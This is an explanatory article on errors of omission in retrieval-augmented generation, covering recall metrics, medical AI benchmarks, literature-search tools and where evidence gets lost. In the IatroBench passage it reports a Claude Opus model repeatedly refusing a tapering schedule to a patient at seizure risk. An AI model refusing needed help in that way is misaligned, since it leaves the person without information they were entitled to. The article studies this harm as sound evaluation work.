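# Errors of omission in retrieval-augmented generation and how to audit them

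## What is an error of omission in retrieval-augmented generation?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, and a language model then answers a question using the passages the search returned. Doctors consult clinical tools that work this way, and companies build similar tools to search their own files. An error of omission occurs when the answer leaves out information that a competent answer must contain. Even if every sentence is true and cites a real source, the answer can mislead a reader if it omits a contrary study, a safety warning or an expert recommendation.

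The term RAG dates from 2020, when Patrick Lewis and colleagues paired a search component with a text-generating model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why the method spread in their survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. A language model on its own has only the information it was trained on, which excludes a client's files and yesterday's news, and it cannot identify the passage that supports a correct answer. RAG supplies the model with retrieved text without changing the model itself.

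### From a collection to a cited answer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text before anyone asks a question. The software also has to cut the documents into passages, called chunks, that are short enough for a search to compare. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length with some overlap, which can split a text in the middle of a thought. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a working system to study its mistakes. In one example of this problem, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer explains that "the country" faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. It never names the Philippines, so the retriever gives it a low score and doesn't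 return it.

The retriever is the component that scores passages against a question. Lexical retrieval scores them by the words they share with it, and its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones. It is dependable for proper names, product codes and other exact strings, and it fails when the question and the passage express one idea in different words. Dense retrieval addresses that weakness. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training places texts of similar meaning close together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and a passage's vector e:

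sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system computes the passage vectors once, in advance, which makes the search fast. Many systems run both lexical and dense retrieval and merge the rankings, a default that Tang and colleagues consider robust because the two methods fail in different cases. Both methods score a passage by its resemblance to the question and don't account for how much it matters to the person asking.

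The retriever then passes on the k highest-scoring passages, the "top k", and drops the rest. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a comparison of ways to split documents, uses k = 5 in its main experiments. At that setting, the sixth-ranked passage has no more influence on the answer than a document that was never in the collection. Some systems soften this cutoff by retrieving a larger batch and reordering it with a reranker, a second model that reads each passage together with the question. They then pass on only the top passages in the new order.

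Last, software puts the surviving passages into a prompt with the question and some instructions, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer. The standard prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instructs the model to answer only from the supplied context, to say so when the context is insufficient, and to cite its sources by document number. These instructions guard against fabrication, but none requires the model to report everything important in the passages.

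Newer "agentic" systems let the model decide whether to search, how to word the query and when to stop. A second search can make up for a poor first one, which is impossible in a system that searches only once. But a model that stops early misses whatever the next search would have found, and in the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the model could not control what the collection contained.

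### What counts as an omission

Ehud Reiter, who works on text generation at the University of Aberdeen, distinguishes hallucinations from omissions in *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026). A hallucination occurs when a text contains false information, and an omission occurs when important information is missing from it. This definition of omission is difficult to apply because it requires a judgment about which information is important.

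Sometimes the question alone is enough to show that an answer has left something out. A user of Leung and colleagues' system asked what sentences two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, had received. The answer correctly stated that Cooper got four years but did not mention Nelson, who got three.

A response can also omit information that the user never asked for. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, studied a chatbot's replies to mental health questions. They counted an omission whenever a reply lacked clinically substantive or safety-critical content that one would reasonably expect, such as crisis resources in a reply about self-harm, even if the user had not asked for it. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) also counts missing caveats and limitations as omissions.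 In journalism research, one definition in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) similarly covers articles that lack facts a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly, even if everything in them is true.

Under all of these definitions, whether leaving something out is an error depends on the reader's question and the decision they have to make, not on the text itself. Leaving out a warning about pregnancy is a serious error in an answer to a woman choosing a medicine, but no error in an answer to a historian who wants to know when the medicine went on sale. In *Lecture 5* of a Cambridge course on information retrieval, Simone Teufel draws the same distinction for search engines, between the query and the information need behind it. Her example is a person who wants to know whether red wine protects against heart attacks better than white. A report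 of a speech that was, at heart, an attack on the wine lobby over red and white wine and drunk driving closely matches the words of the query but is useless to that person. A passage can also share few words with the query and still be the one the person needed.

Omissions are easier to define in summaries than in RAG answers, because a summary can omit only what its source text contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which deals with software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, defines an omission as information that the encounter established but the note does not record. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, by Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, also uses the original input as the basis for comparison. A RAG answer has no such readily available limit, because the generator receives only a selection of passages, and retrieval may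 have left out the decisive document.

Fabrication is the opposite of omission. Leung and colleagues' system, when asked for the medical history of a patient who had been generally healthy, gave a history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in the records. Medicine has older names for these two faults, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses them in its test of medical advice from AI systems. Recommending an inappropriate action is an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one is an error of omission.

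In practice, an omission during retrieval can lead to a false statement in the answer. Leung and colleagues describe a question about which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer sentence. The retriever found the passage with Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to be included in the context. The answer then wrongly gave Torres's four years as the longer sentence, while noting that the context did not mention Price's.

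A refusal to answer is different again, mainly because the reader can see it. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, a test of medical answers, scores harm from omission from 0 to 4 and harm from commission separately from 0 to 3. A complete refusal to engage with the user's situation scores 4 for omission, which is sensible as a measure of harm because the patient goes without the information whether the model refuses or leaves it out. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of a tranquilliser left, no doctor willing to prescribe more, and a real risk of seizures on stopping suddenly. A Claude Opus model, since superseded, declined to give a tapering schedule in all five graded responses, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. That patient knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. A reader whose answer merely lacks the warning has no sign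 that anything is missing, which is a good reason for an audit to count refusals and omissions separately. Declining is correct when the collection does not hold the answer, as Leung and colleagues point out.

That leaves brevity. Most generated text condenses its input, and Reiter observes that adding unimportant material can make a text less useful. What separates a harmless cut from an error is whether the missing item is decisive evidence, meaning evidence whose presence would change the conclusion, its certainty or the action a reader takes. A seventh study that agrees with six others is rarely decisive. Three kinds of evidence often are:

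- **Contrary studies** lower the certainty of a finding or overturn it. Suppose three small trials report that a supplement shortens colds and one large trial finds no effect. An answer that cites only the small trials will sound far surer than the evidence allows.
- **Safety warnings** restrict who can act on a finding. A painkiller may work well and still be the wrong choice for someone on blood thinners, if a regulator has warned that the two together cause bleeding.
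- **Consensus statements** are recommendations that an expert body issues after weighing the studies together. A patient who reads that a new drug lowers blood pressure will ask for it. If the specialists' guideline puts an older drug first, the patient should have read that as well.

Lack of space seldom justifies leaving such things out, since adding them takes only a clause or a sentence. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews that mislead even though they state only facts, reports that adding the missing background or condition is often enough to stop readers from drawing the wrong inference.

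### Precision, recall and F1

Information retrieval has long had separate numbers for the two ways of going wrong. Precision is the share of the retrieved items that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system retrieved. If TP stands for relevant items retrieved, FP for irrelevant items retrieved and FN for relevant items missed, then:

precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

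Teufel gives the example of a search that returns 60 documents, 20 of them relevant, from a collection that holds 80 relevant ones. Precision (P) is 20/60, or one third, and recall (R) is 20/80, or one quarter. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which here is 2/7, or about 0.29. A general form, (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R), gives recall more weight than precision when β is above 1.

The same arithmetic applies to an answer once it is split into single statements or recommendations. Wu and colleagues write that precision reflects how well a system avoids errors of commission, and recall how well it avoids errors of omission. Either number alone is easy to raise. A search engine that returns every document has perfect recall, and high precision is usually easy to achieve at very low recall. An answer consisting of one well-supported sentence has perfect precision. Faithfulness, the share of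 an answer's claims that its sources support, is a precision measure, so it does not measure omissions either.

Recall is also harder to compute, because its denominator includes relevant documents the system never returned, and someone has to identify them. "Precision at k", the precision of the first k results, needs no estimate of how many relevant documents exist, which the textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* lists as an advantage. For the same reason, it cannot show how many the search missed. Web users tolerate missed pages well, since many others may answer their question equally well. Teufel contrasts them with people searching patents or case law, who must not overlook anything and whose information is typically in a single document. A question about whether a drug is safe is more like a patent search than a web search in this respect.

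### Ten facts about an invented drug

Suppose a patient asks a RAG system whether to take a fictional drug, X, to prevent migraine. Experts agree that a good answer needs ten facts. Six are favourable findings from studies. Two are results from trials in which the drug did no better than a placebo. One is a regulator's warning about heart rhythm problems in people with kidney disease, and one is a guideline recommendation to try an older drug first. The retriever misses the two placebo trial results but finds the other eight facts. The generator then states the six favourable findings accurately, with citations, but leaves out the warning and the recommendation.

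| Kind of fact | Needed | Retrieved | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable findings | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Contrary trials | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator's warning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guideline recommendation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **6** |

Every statement in the answer is correct and relevant, so its precision is 6/6, or 1.0. Its recall is 6/10, because two facts were lost in retrieval and two in the writing. F1 is 0.75, and the F-score with β = 2, which gives recall more weight, is about 0.65. None of these scores looks alarming, even though the answer tells the patient only that the drug works and omits the four facts that bear most directly on whether to take it.

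Plain recall does not reflect this because it counts every fact equally. An answer with all four of those facts and just two favourable findings would also score 0.6, but it would serve the patient much better. One remedy is to weight facts by the harm that omitting them could cause, as Wu and colleagues do when they give severe errors more weight than mild ones. If each of the four decisive facts counted three times as much as a favourable finding, the needed total would be 18 and the original answer's recall would fall to 6/18, about 0.33. The factor of three is arbitrary, and someone with medical knowledge would have to justify any figure that replaced it.

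### Why researchers have studied hallucination more

Research has so far concentrated on what answers wrongly include. In February 2026, Reiter ran a quick search of the papers from two leading language technology conferences. For the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, he got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". For EMNLP 2025, he found 64 papers on hallucination and one on omission. An archive of the field's papers from early 2024 had shown a ratio of about five to one, so the imbalance seems to have grown.

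A search for one word misses work that uses "coverage" or "completeness" instead, so the true gap is surely smaller than 96 to 0. The imbalance is still hard to dispute, and it does not match where RAG systems go wrong. When Leung and colleagues had a language model sort 832 wrong answers from their system by cause, it attributed 34 to fabricated content and 229 to relevant passages that the retriever had missed. These counts are rough because the model's labels matched human labels on the type of error only 40.3% of the time. A missed passage can also lead to a false answer or a needless refusal as well as an incomplete one. Even so, fabrication would have to be several times more common than the model's count suggests to equal missed passages.

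Reiter suspects that researchers have gone for the "low-hanging fruit". To find hallucinations, an evaluator splits a text into claims and checks whether each is true, so the text supplies the list of things to check. Increasingly, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) does the checking. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, warns that such judges work well for some purposes and badly for others, and that many researchers never find out which applies to them. Some judges do not look for omissions at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* prints the instructions for one that a developer of clinical note software used on its own product. These instructions state that information in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error.

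Readers can't easily make up for an omission. Ni and colleagues call omission a "silent" failure because a reply can be coherent and kind but still lack the one step that mattered, and a person in distress is the least likely to notice.

To find an omission, an evaluator needs a list of what the text should include, which the text itself does not supply. Translation is an exception, because a translation should include everything in the original. For summaries, researchers have since 2004 used a technique called Pyramid, which checks a text against a prepared list of the content it should include. Reiter points out that for most other generated text, somebody must first work out which content the reader's purpose requires, and that this takes knowledge of the subject and of the reader's situation. Domain experts can do this by hand. A language model could in principle do it too, but Reiter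 says he does not know how well that works.

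## How often do working systems leave out evidence that matters?

Omissions are common in the systems researchers have tested, but the rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. Wu and colleagues put 100 specialist consultations to language models and clinical RAG tools. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots with web search for the studies behind a medical question. On average, an answer cited 39% of the studies that expert reviewers had used.

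### Advice on specialist consultations

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, draws on 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. The team chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and altered details so that nobody could identify a patient. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This produced 1,000 variants of the 100 base cases.

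The team asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions on every case, to work out what an answer might recommend. Merging duplicates reduced 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 distinct actions, including tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up visits. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9. An answer should recommend any action that scores 7 or more, and leaving it out is a harm of omission. Recommending an action that scores 3 or less is a harm of commission. Scores from 4 to 6 mean that the right choice is uncertain. The potential harm is mild for scores of 7 and 3, moderate for 8 and 2, and severe for 9 and 1. An action counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

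Precision and recall then use weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case calls for one action in the severe tier, two in the moderate tier and four in the mild tier, for a total weight of 44. An answer that misses only the severe-tier action covers six of the seven actions, so its plain recall is 86%, but its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, so the weights don't estimate how much worse one harm is than another.

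The team tested 20 language models and four widely used clinical RAG tools. It also scored a "do nothing" answer, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. An empty answer can't recommend anything dangerous, so all of that potential harm comes from omission. The worst system had the potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases, about two thirds of the rate for doing nothing. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, and omissions made up a larger share of the severe errors in weaker systems.

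The RAG tools outperformed the strongest general models, and their scores held up better when details of a case changed. That is encouraging, since doctors already rely on such tools. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations of one of them, cites the company's own figure that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily. But NOHARM compared finished products, so it can't show that retrieval put the RAG tools ahead. Developers of clinical tools also write detailed instructions for the model. Several of the tools scored better without the researchers' prompt asking for a complete answer, whereas general models scored best with it.

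The scoring may overstate omissions. A language model does the grading, and although it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, it often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. The scoring may also understate omissions, because the list of actions came from language models. If none of the eight proposed an important action, no system would lose marks for missing it.

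Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI tools. AI assistance improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. The transcripts show that they fell short because they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, though those who sent more did no better.

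Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either the physicians or the model achieved alone. The team calculated this afterward, and no physician in the trial worked that way, but it suggests that the physicians and the model missed different things. Similarly, when models reviewed answers, review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than self-review. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations made the advice worse.

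The omissions in NOHARM are missing actions, which only partly measure missing evidence. In a simplified example from Wu and colleagues, a good answer for an uncomplicated urinary tract infection recommends a urine test and the guidelines' first-choice antibiotic, and tells the patient which symptoms should bring them back. An answer without that last item is incomplete, even if the system lost no study or guideline. An answer can also name the right drug and earn full marks while leaving out two trials in which the drug failed. Wu and colleagues did not grade citations, so they would not have noticed. A list of actions does catch lost evidence when it changes what the doctor should do, as when an answer skips the recommended antibiotic because the guideline never reached the model.

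### How many of the relevant studies do AI research tools find?

Systematic reviews allow a more direct test. A review team searches several databases, screens the results against fixed rules and publishes a list of the studies it included. Researchers can put the same question to an AI tool and count how many of those studies it finds.

Liu and colleagues did this with 20 reviews from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a leading collection in medicine. The reviews came out in mid-2026, too late to be in the chatbots' training data, and together included 442 studies. The team wrote each question in the voice of a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and put each version to each chatbot four times, for 720 answers in all. They asked for individual studies, with a list at the end, and told the chatbots not to use existing reviews.

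In these July 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 found 63.1% of the included studies per answer, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.3%. Much of the difference comes from how many studies each model listed, which was about 16 per answer for GPT-5.5 and about four for Gemini. The average review included 22 studies, so an answer listing four could cover less than a fifth of them even if every citation were correct. Gemini's citations were the most likely of the three to be on the reviewers' list. Recall was also higher when the user claimed to be a researcher (42.8%) than when the user claimed to be a patient (36.1%), although the questions were otherwise nearly identical.

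Repeating the question finds more of the studies, but not all of them. The 720 answers together cited 74.2% of the studies, and no chatbot mentioned the other 114 in any role or repetition. Fabrication was rare, as only 23 citations, all from Claude, did not match a real publication. Checking that every cited study existed would therefore have revealed very little wrong with the answers, even though they omitted six in ten of the studies on average.

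It is less certain whether those gaps would mislead anyone. The studies that no answer cited were smaller, with a median of 97 participants against 195 for the rest. After adjusting for publication year, citation rate and open access, Liu and colleagues found that each doubling of a study's size raised its odds of being cited by 50%. Large trials usually dominate a combined estimate, so an answer can miss several small ones and still reach the right conclusion. The team did not test whether the chatbots' conclusions were right. The ban on reviews also made the task harder than everyday use, where a chatbot could cite the Cochrane review and so point the reader to all of its studies.

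Recall appears to have improved since the older evaluations that Liu and colleagues cite. In one, the best of six systems found five of the 14 studies in an obstetric review. In another, ChatGPT found one of 24 randomised trials and Bing AI found two.

Elicit, a commercial research assistant built for literature searches, is among the most studied of these tools. The UBC Wiki's guide to AI search tools describes the papers comparing Elicit with other methods as the most robust so far. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested the paid version against four published reviews in February and March 2025. For each review question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it rated most relevant and then screened them. Its average recall was 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for a review of physical activity programmes to 69.2% for one on fertility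 treatment.

Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications that the original teams had included. It never found 91 of these and screened out the other 34. It could have found 76 of the 91, because they were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searched. One publication on breast reconstruction met every inclusion criterion but was screened out because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off required a score above 4.8.

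The human searchers also missed 11 eligible publications that Elicit found, several of them in journals outside the databases they had searched. Lau and Golder put the recall of the original searches at 94.5%, which is probably too high because the calculation leaves out any study that neither Elicit nor the human team found. Elicit's precision was 41.8%, against 7.55% for the original searches, so its users had much less to read.

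Elicit now reports much better results. On the company's blog, Prasad (2026) gives a search recall of 95% across 994 Cochrane reviews, with 97% of relevant papers passing abstract screening and 99% passing full-text screening. If those losses are independent, about 91% of the relevant studies would remain after all three stages (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99).

Both the product and the test have changed since 2025. The version Lau and Golder tested considered 500 papers, while Elicit says its search can now gather up to 40,000 from several sources. A search that large makes it much easier to find nearly all the relevant papers, provided that the screening afterwards is good. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by researchers from Pfizer and Elicit, describes a Cochrane-based test that used the titles of the reviews as search queries. This may also have helped, because a Cochrane title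 typically names the treatment and the condition precisely, which a worried patient may not do. Repeating Lau and Golder's test independently on the current product would show how much of the gain is real.

When a language model writes the search, the wording of its prompt affects how many relevant studies the search finds. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports a test on 81 published reviews, in which the model first broke each review's question into parts such as the patients and the treatment. The resulting searches found an average of 62% of the included studies, and a better prompt for that first step raised the average to 87%. The average is a poor guide to any single search, because under the original prompt 35 searches found every included study and 18 found none.

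"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, have done worse on a related task. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of them the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language model research and asked them to find the 3,815 papers categorised in those surveys. OpenAI's o3 agent found the most, 20.9%, and four of the seven found less than 7%. Three more recent agents, working from a neutral description of the topic, reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers. In 119 of 504 runs, the agents even retrieved the survey the test was based on.

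Reading these figures as omission rates exaggerates the problem. Experts writing a survey choose which papers to discuss, and other experts might choose differently, whereas a systematic review tries to include every study that meets its inclusion criteria.

The reports also vary from one run to the next. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a small comparison that ran the same prompt three times on each of three companies' deep research tools. Across its three runs, one tool cited 81 different papers, another 66 and the third 40. The OpenAI and Anthropic tools cited only primary research and no reviews, which is a concern when a question calls for a consensus view.

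*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises a continuously updated review for a US government health research agency. The review covers 18 studies of 22 AI search tools, with evidence up to October 2025. Median recall was 17%, but individual results ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. The evidence also predates the 2026 systems.

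| Test | Studies to find | What counts as found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, three chatbots | 442 studies in 20 Cochrane reviews | Cited in one answer | 17.3% to 63.1% |
| Lau and Golder, Elicit in early 2025 | Publications in four reviews | Among the top 500 papers and passed screening | 39.5% |
| Prasad, Elicit in 2026 | Studies in 994 Cochrane reviews | Returned by the search, before screening | 95% |
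| *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* | Studies in 81 reviews | Returned by the search, before screening | 62% to 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues, seven deep research agents | 3,815 papers in 72 expert surveys | Retrieved for the report | 3.2% to 20.9% |

### Missing warnings in answers to patients

Patients need the warnings that apply to them, though rarely a full list of studies. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public chatbots on 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease in June and July 2026. Five clinicians judged each answer against current guidelines without knowing which chatbot had written it. By majority vote, they found 30 of the 252 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe.

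The most common fault, in nine of the 30, was incomplete information about a medicine, such as its uses, required monitoring or side effects. Another six gave advice about fluids that wasn't tailored enough to the individual patient. Doubao, for instance, recommended daily limits as low as 600 to 800 millilitres at one stage of the disease without establishing how much urine the patient passed or whether they had heart failure. A patient who followed that advice could restrict fluids unnecessarily or put off seeing a doctor. This error is hard to classify as solely an omission or a false statement, because the limit might suit some patients but becomes dangerous when the answer doesn't specify which ones.

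A DeepSeek answer described an early fall in kidney function after a patient starts a protective drug as a "good sign" and gave a fixed range for it. Some decline can be expected with these drugs, but the answer could reassure a patient about a fall that needs attention. Yu and colleagues conclude that the dangers came mostly from missing qualifications and overconfident advice, and that patients may have trouble spotting these dangers. Every chatbot gave at least three potentially unsafe answers, and the differences between chatbots were not statistically significant.

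The team did not switch on web search, although some of the products may have used it by default. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a system found a warning and left it out or never looked for one. It does show that consumer products used by patients omit warnings.

An older study suggests how quickly omission rates can change. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to 140 consumer health questions from clinicians and two Google models. Neither model retrieved documents, and both are long superseded. Clinicians judged that important information was missing from 47.6% of the answers by Flan-PaLM, a general model, and from 15.3% of those by Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM that its developers had adapted with a few examples of good medical answers. The rate for clinicians' own answers was 11.1%.

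As omissions fell, inappropriate or incorrect content rose slightly, from 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers to 18.7% of Med-PaLM's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM wrote in more detail, which reduced omissions but created more chances to be wrong. Only 1.4% of the clinicians' answers contained such content, so omission was by far their more common fault. Only one clinician rated each answer, and another might have judged it differently.

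### Why these rates cannot be pooled

These results can't be meaningfully averaged into a single omission rate because they measure different things. NOHARM reports the share of cases with potential for severe harm, Liu and colleagues the share of known studies that an answer cites, and Singhal and colleagues the share of answers with any important gap. IatroBench grades severity instead. Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, reviewed 31 studies and reported incomplete responses in 19 of them (61%). Because this is a percentage of studies, a study with a few incomplete answers counts the same as one with hundreds. They had planned to combine the results statistically but gave up because the populations, systems and outcomes differed too much.

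The choice of unit alone can change a rate several times over. Suppose an answer needs n facts, and a system leaves out each one with probability p, independently of the others. The share of facts missing is then p, but the share of answers with at least one fact missing is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5% and an answer needs ten facts, 40% of answers will omit at least one. With 22 facts, the number of studies in an average review from Liu and colleagues' test, the figure is 68%. An evaluator who counts missing facts could therefore report 5% for the same system that another, counting incomplete answers, reports at 68%. These calculations assume that omissions are independent. In practice, a single failed search can lose several facts together, but the share of incomplete answers still rises with the number of facts needed.

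The judges also differ. Three physicians had to agree before NOHARM counted an action as severe, while a single clinician decided what was important in the Med-PaLM study. Some of the systems searched for documents and others answered mostly from training, so a combined rate would mix retrieval failures with gaps in what a model had learned. The models also span three years of rapid change. Comparisons within one test are safer because the systems answer the same questions and are judged by the same standard. Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that GPT-5.5 found more of the reviewers' studies than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in July 2026, but they do not show how often either would leave a warning out of an answer about kidney disease.

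## At which stage is the evidence lost?

Evidence can go missing before the search, during it, or while the model writes. In most recent tests that separate retrieval from writing, retrieval loses more evidence than writing does. The balance depends on the task, though, and when developers improve retrieval, the model often leaves out more of what it receives.

### Retrieval recall times utilization

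Let N be the facts that an answer needs, R the needed facts in the passages that reached the generator, and A the needed facts in the answer. Vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. Evidence recall is then |A| / |N|, and retrieval recall is |R| / |N|. Utilization is the share of R that also appears in A. If every needed fact in the answer came from the passages, utilization is simply |A| / |R|, and |R| cancels:

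|A| / |N| = (|R| / |N|) × (|A| / |R|)

evidence recall = retrieval recall × utilization

For the invented migraine drug, the retriever delivered eight of the ten facts and the generator used six of those eight, so evidence recall is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A perfect generator would raise it to 0.8, and a perfect retriever would raise it to 0.75 if utilization stayed the same. That is doubtful here, because the generator had already dropped the warning and the guideline. If it also dropped the two placebo trials, retrieving them would leave evidence recall at 0.6 and lower utilization to 0.6. Repeating the calculation for decisive evidence alone is therefore useful, and gives 2/4 × 0/2 = 0.

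The identity fails when the model adds facts from memory. Suppose the generator learned about one of the placebo trials in training and mentions it. Evidence recall rises to 0.7, while 0.8 × 0.75 is still 0.6. The formula needs a second term, in which m is the share of the unretrieved facts that the answer supplies anyway:

evidence recall = retrieval recall × utilization + (1 − retrieval recall) × m

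This gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. An evaluator who divides all seven facts in the answer by the eight retrieved could overlook the problem, since 0.8 × 0.875 is also 0.7. But this calculation credits the generator with using a passage it never received, and this version of utilization can exceed 1 if the answer includes enough remembered facts.

A model's memory contributes more when the material is familiar. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) examines questions for which the retriever had not found all the evidence. Four models answered 35% to 71% of these questions correctly when the documents were Wikipedia articles, and 58% when they were computer science papers. On a collection of less familiar scientific pages, they answered none correctly. Some of the correct answers may have come from partial evidence instead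 of memory.

### Evidence that was never in the collection

Low retrieval recall can have two causes. The retriever may rank a document too low, or the document may not be in the collection at all. Separating them gives three factors:

evidence recall = collection coverage × search recall × utilization

Collection coverage is the share of the needed evidence that the collection holds, and search recall is the share of the needed evidence in the collection that the search returns. If one of the two placebo trials was never in the collection, the migraine example becomes 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/8. The result is still 0.6, but even a perfect retriever could not raise evidence recall above 0.9.

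In Lau and Golder's test of Elicit, the database apparently held 180 of the 195 publications, the search retrieved 104 of those, and 70 survived screening. The three factors are about 0.92, 0.58 and 0.67, with screening in place of writing, and their product is 0.36. (Lau and Golder report 39.5%, an average that gives each review equal weight.) Most of the loss occurred in the search, but a perfect search of the same database would still have missed 8% of the publications.

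An evaluator who compiles the list of needed evidence from the collection itself will miss this loss, because collection coverage will always be 100%.

### Expert judgments of medical answers

The most detailed expert evidence on these stages comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, November 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 annotations on answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both since superseded, answered each question with and without retrieval. The experts checked the answers against 1,925 "must-have" statements, the facts essential to a correct response.

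A biomedical retriever returned 16 passages for each question. Only 22% were relevant, meaning they supported at least one must-have statement in full or in part. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the must-have statements (40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions). For 31% of the questions, none of the passages was relevant. The collection included PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks, but the experts judged only the retrieved passages. It is therefore unclear how much of the missing two thirds was in the collection but not retrieved, and how much was not in the collection at all.

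The next loss came when the models selected evidence. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 28%. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Kim and colleagues report that coverage of the must-have statements dropped by nearly 10% from its initial 33% after selection, a much smaller loss than the citation rates suggest. Multiplying the initial coverage by a citation rate would not give evidence recall, because coverage counts statements and citation rates count passages. If two passages support the same statement, citing one is enough.

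Retrieval also made the answers slightly less complete. The share of answers containing every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models. The share of must-have statements covered fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama. The effect depended on what the retriever had found and what the model then cited:

| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
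|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

With retrieval, GPT-4o covered more than 60% of the statements in every row, although the passages supported only 33% of those statements overall. Much of each answer must have come from memory, so the simple identity does not apply to this study.

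The gains in the first row partly result from the grouping, since an answer that cites a passage will probably mention what the passage supports. The last row is more informative: Llama covered 51.3% of these statements on its own, but only 44.8% after receiving passages that did not contain them. Poor retrieval seems to have caused this loss at the writing stage, with the unhelpful passages displacing facts that the model would otherwise have included.

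A model's memory is also a poor substitute for retrieval if the reader wants to check the answer. About 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's did not come from the retrieved passages. Of these, the team could not verify 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

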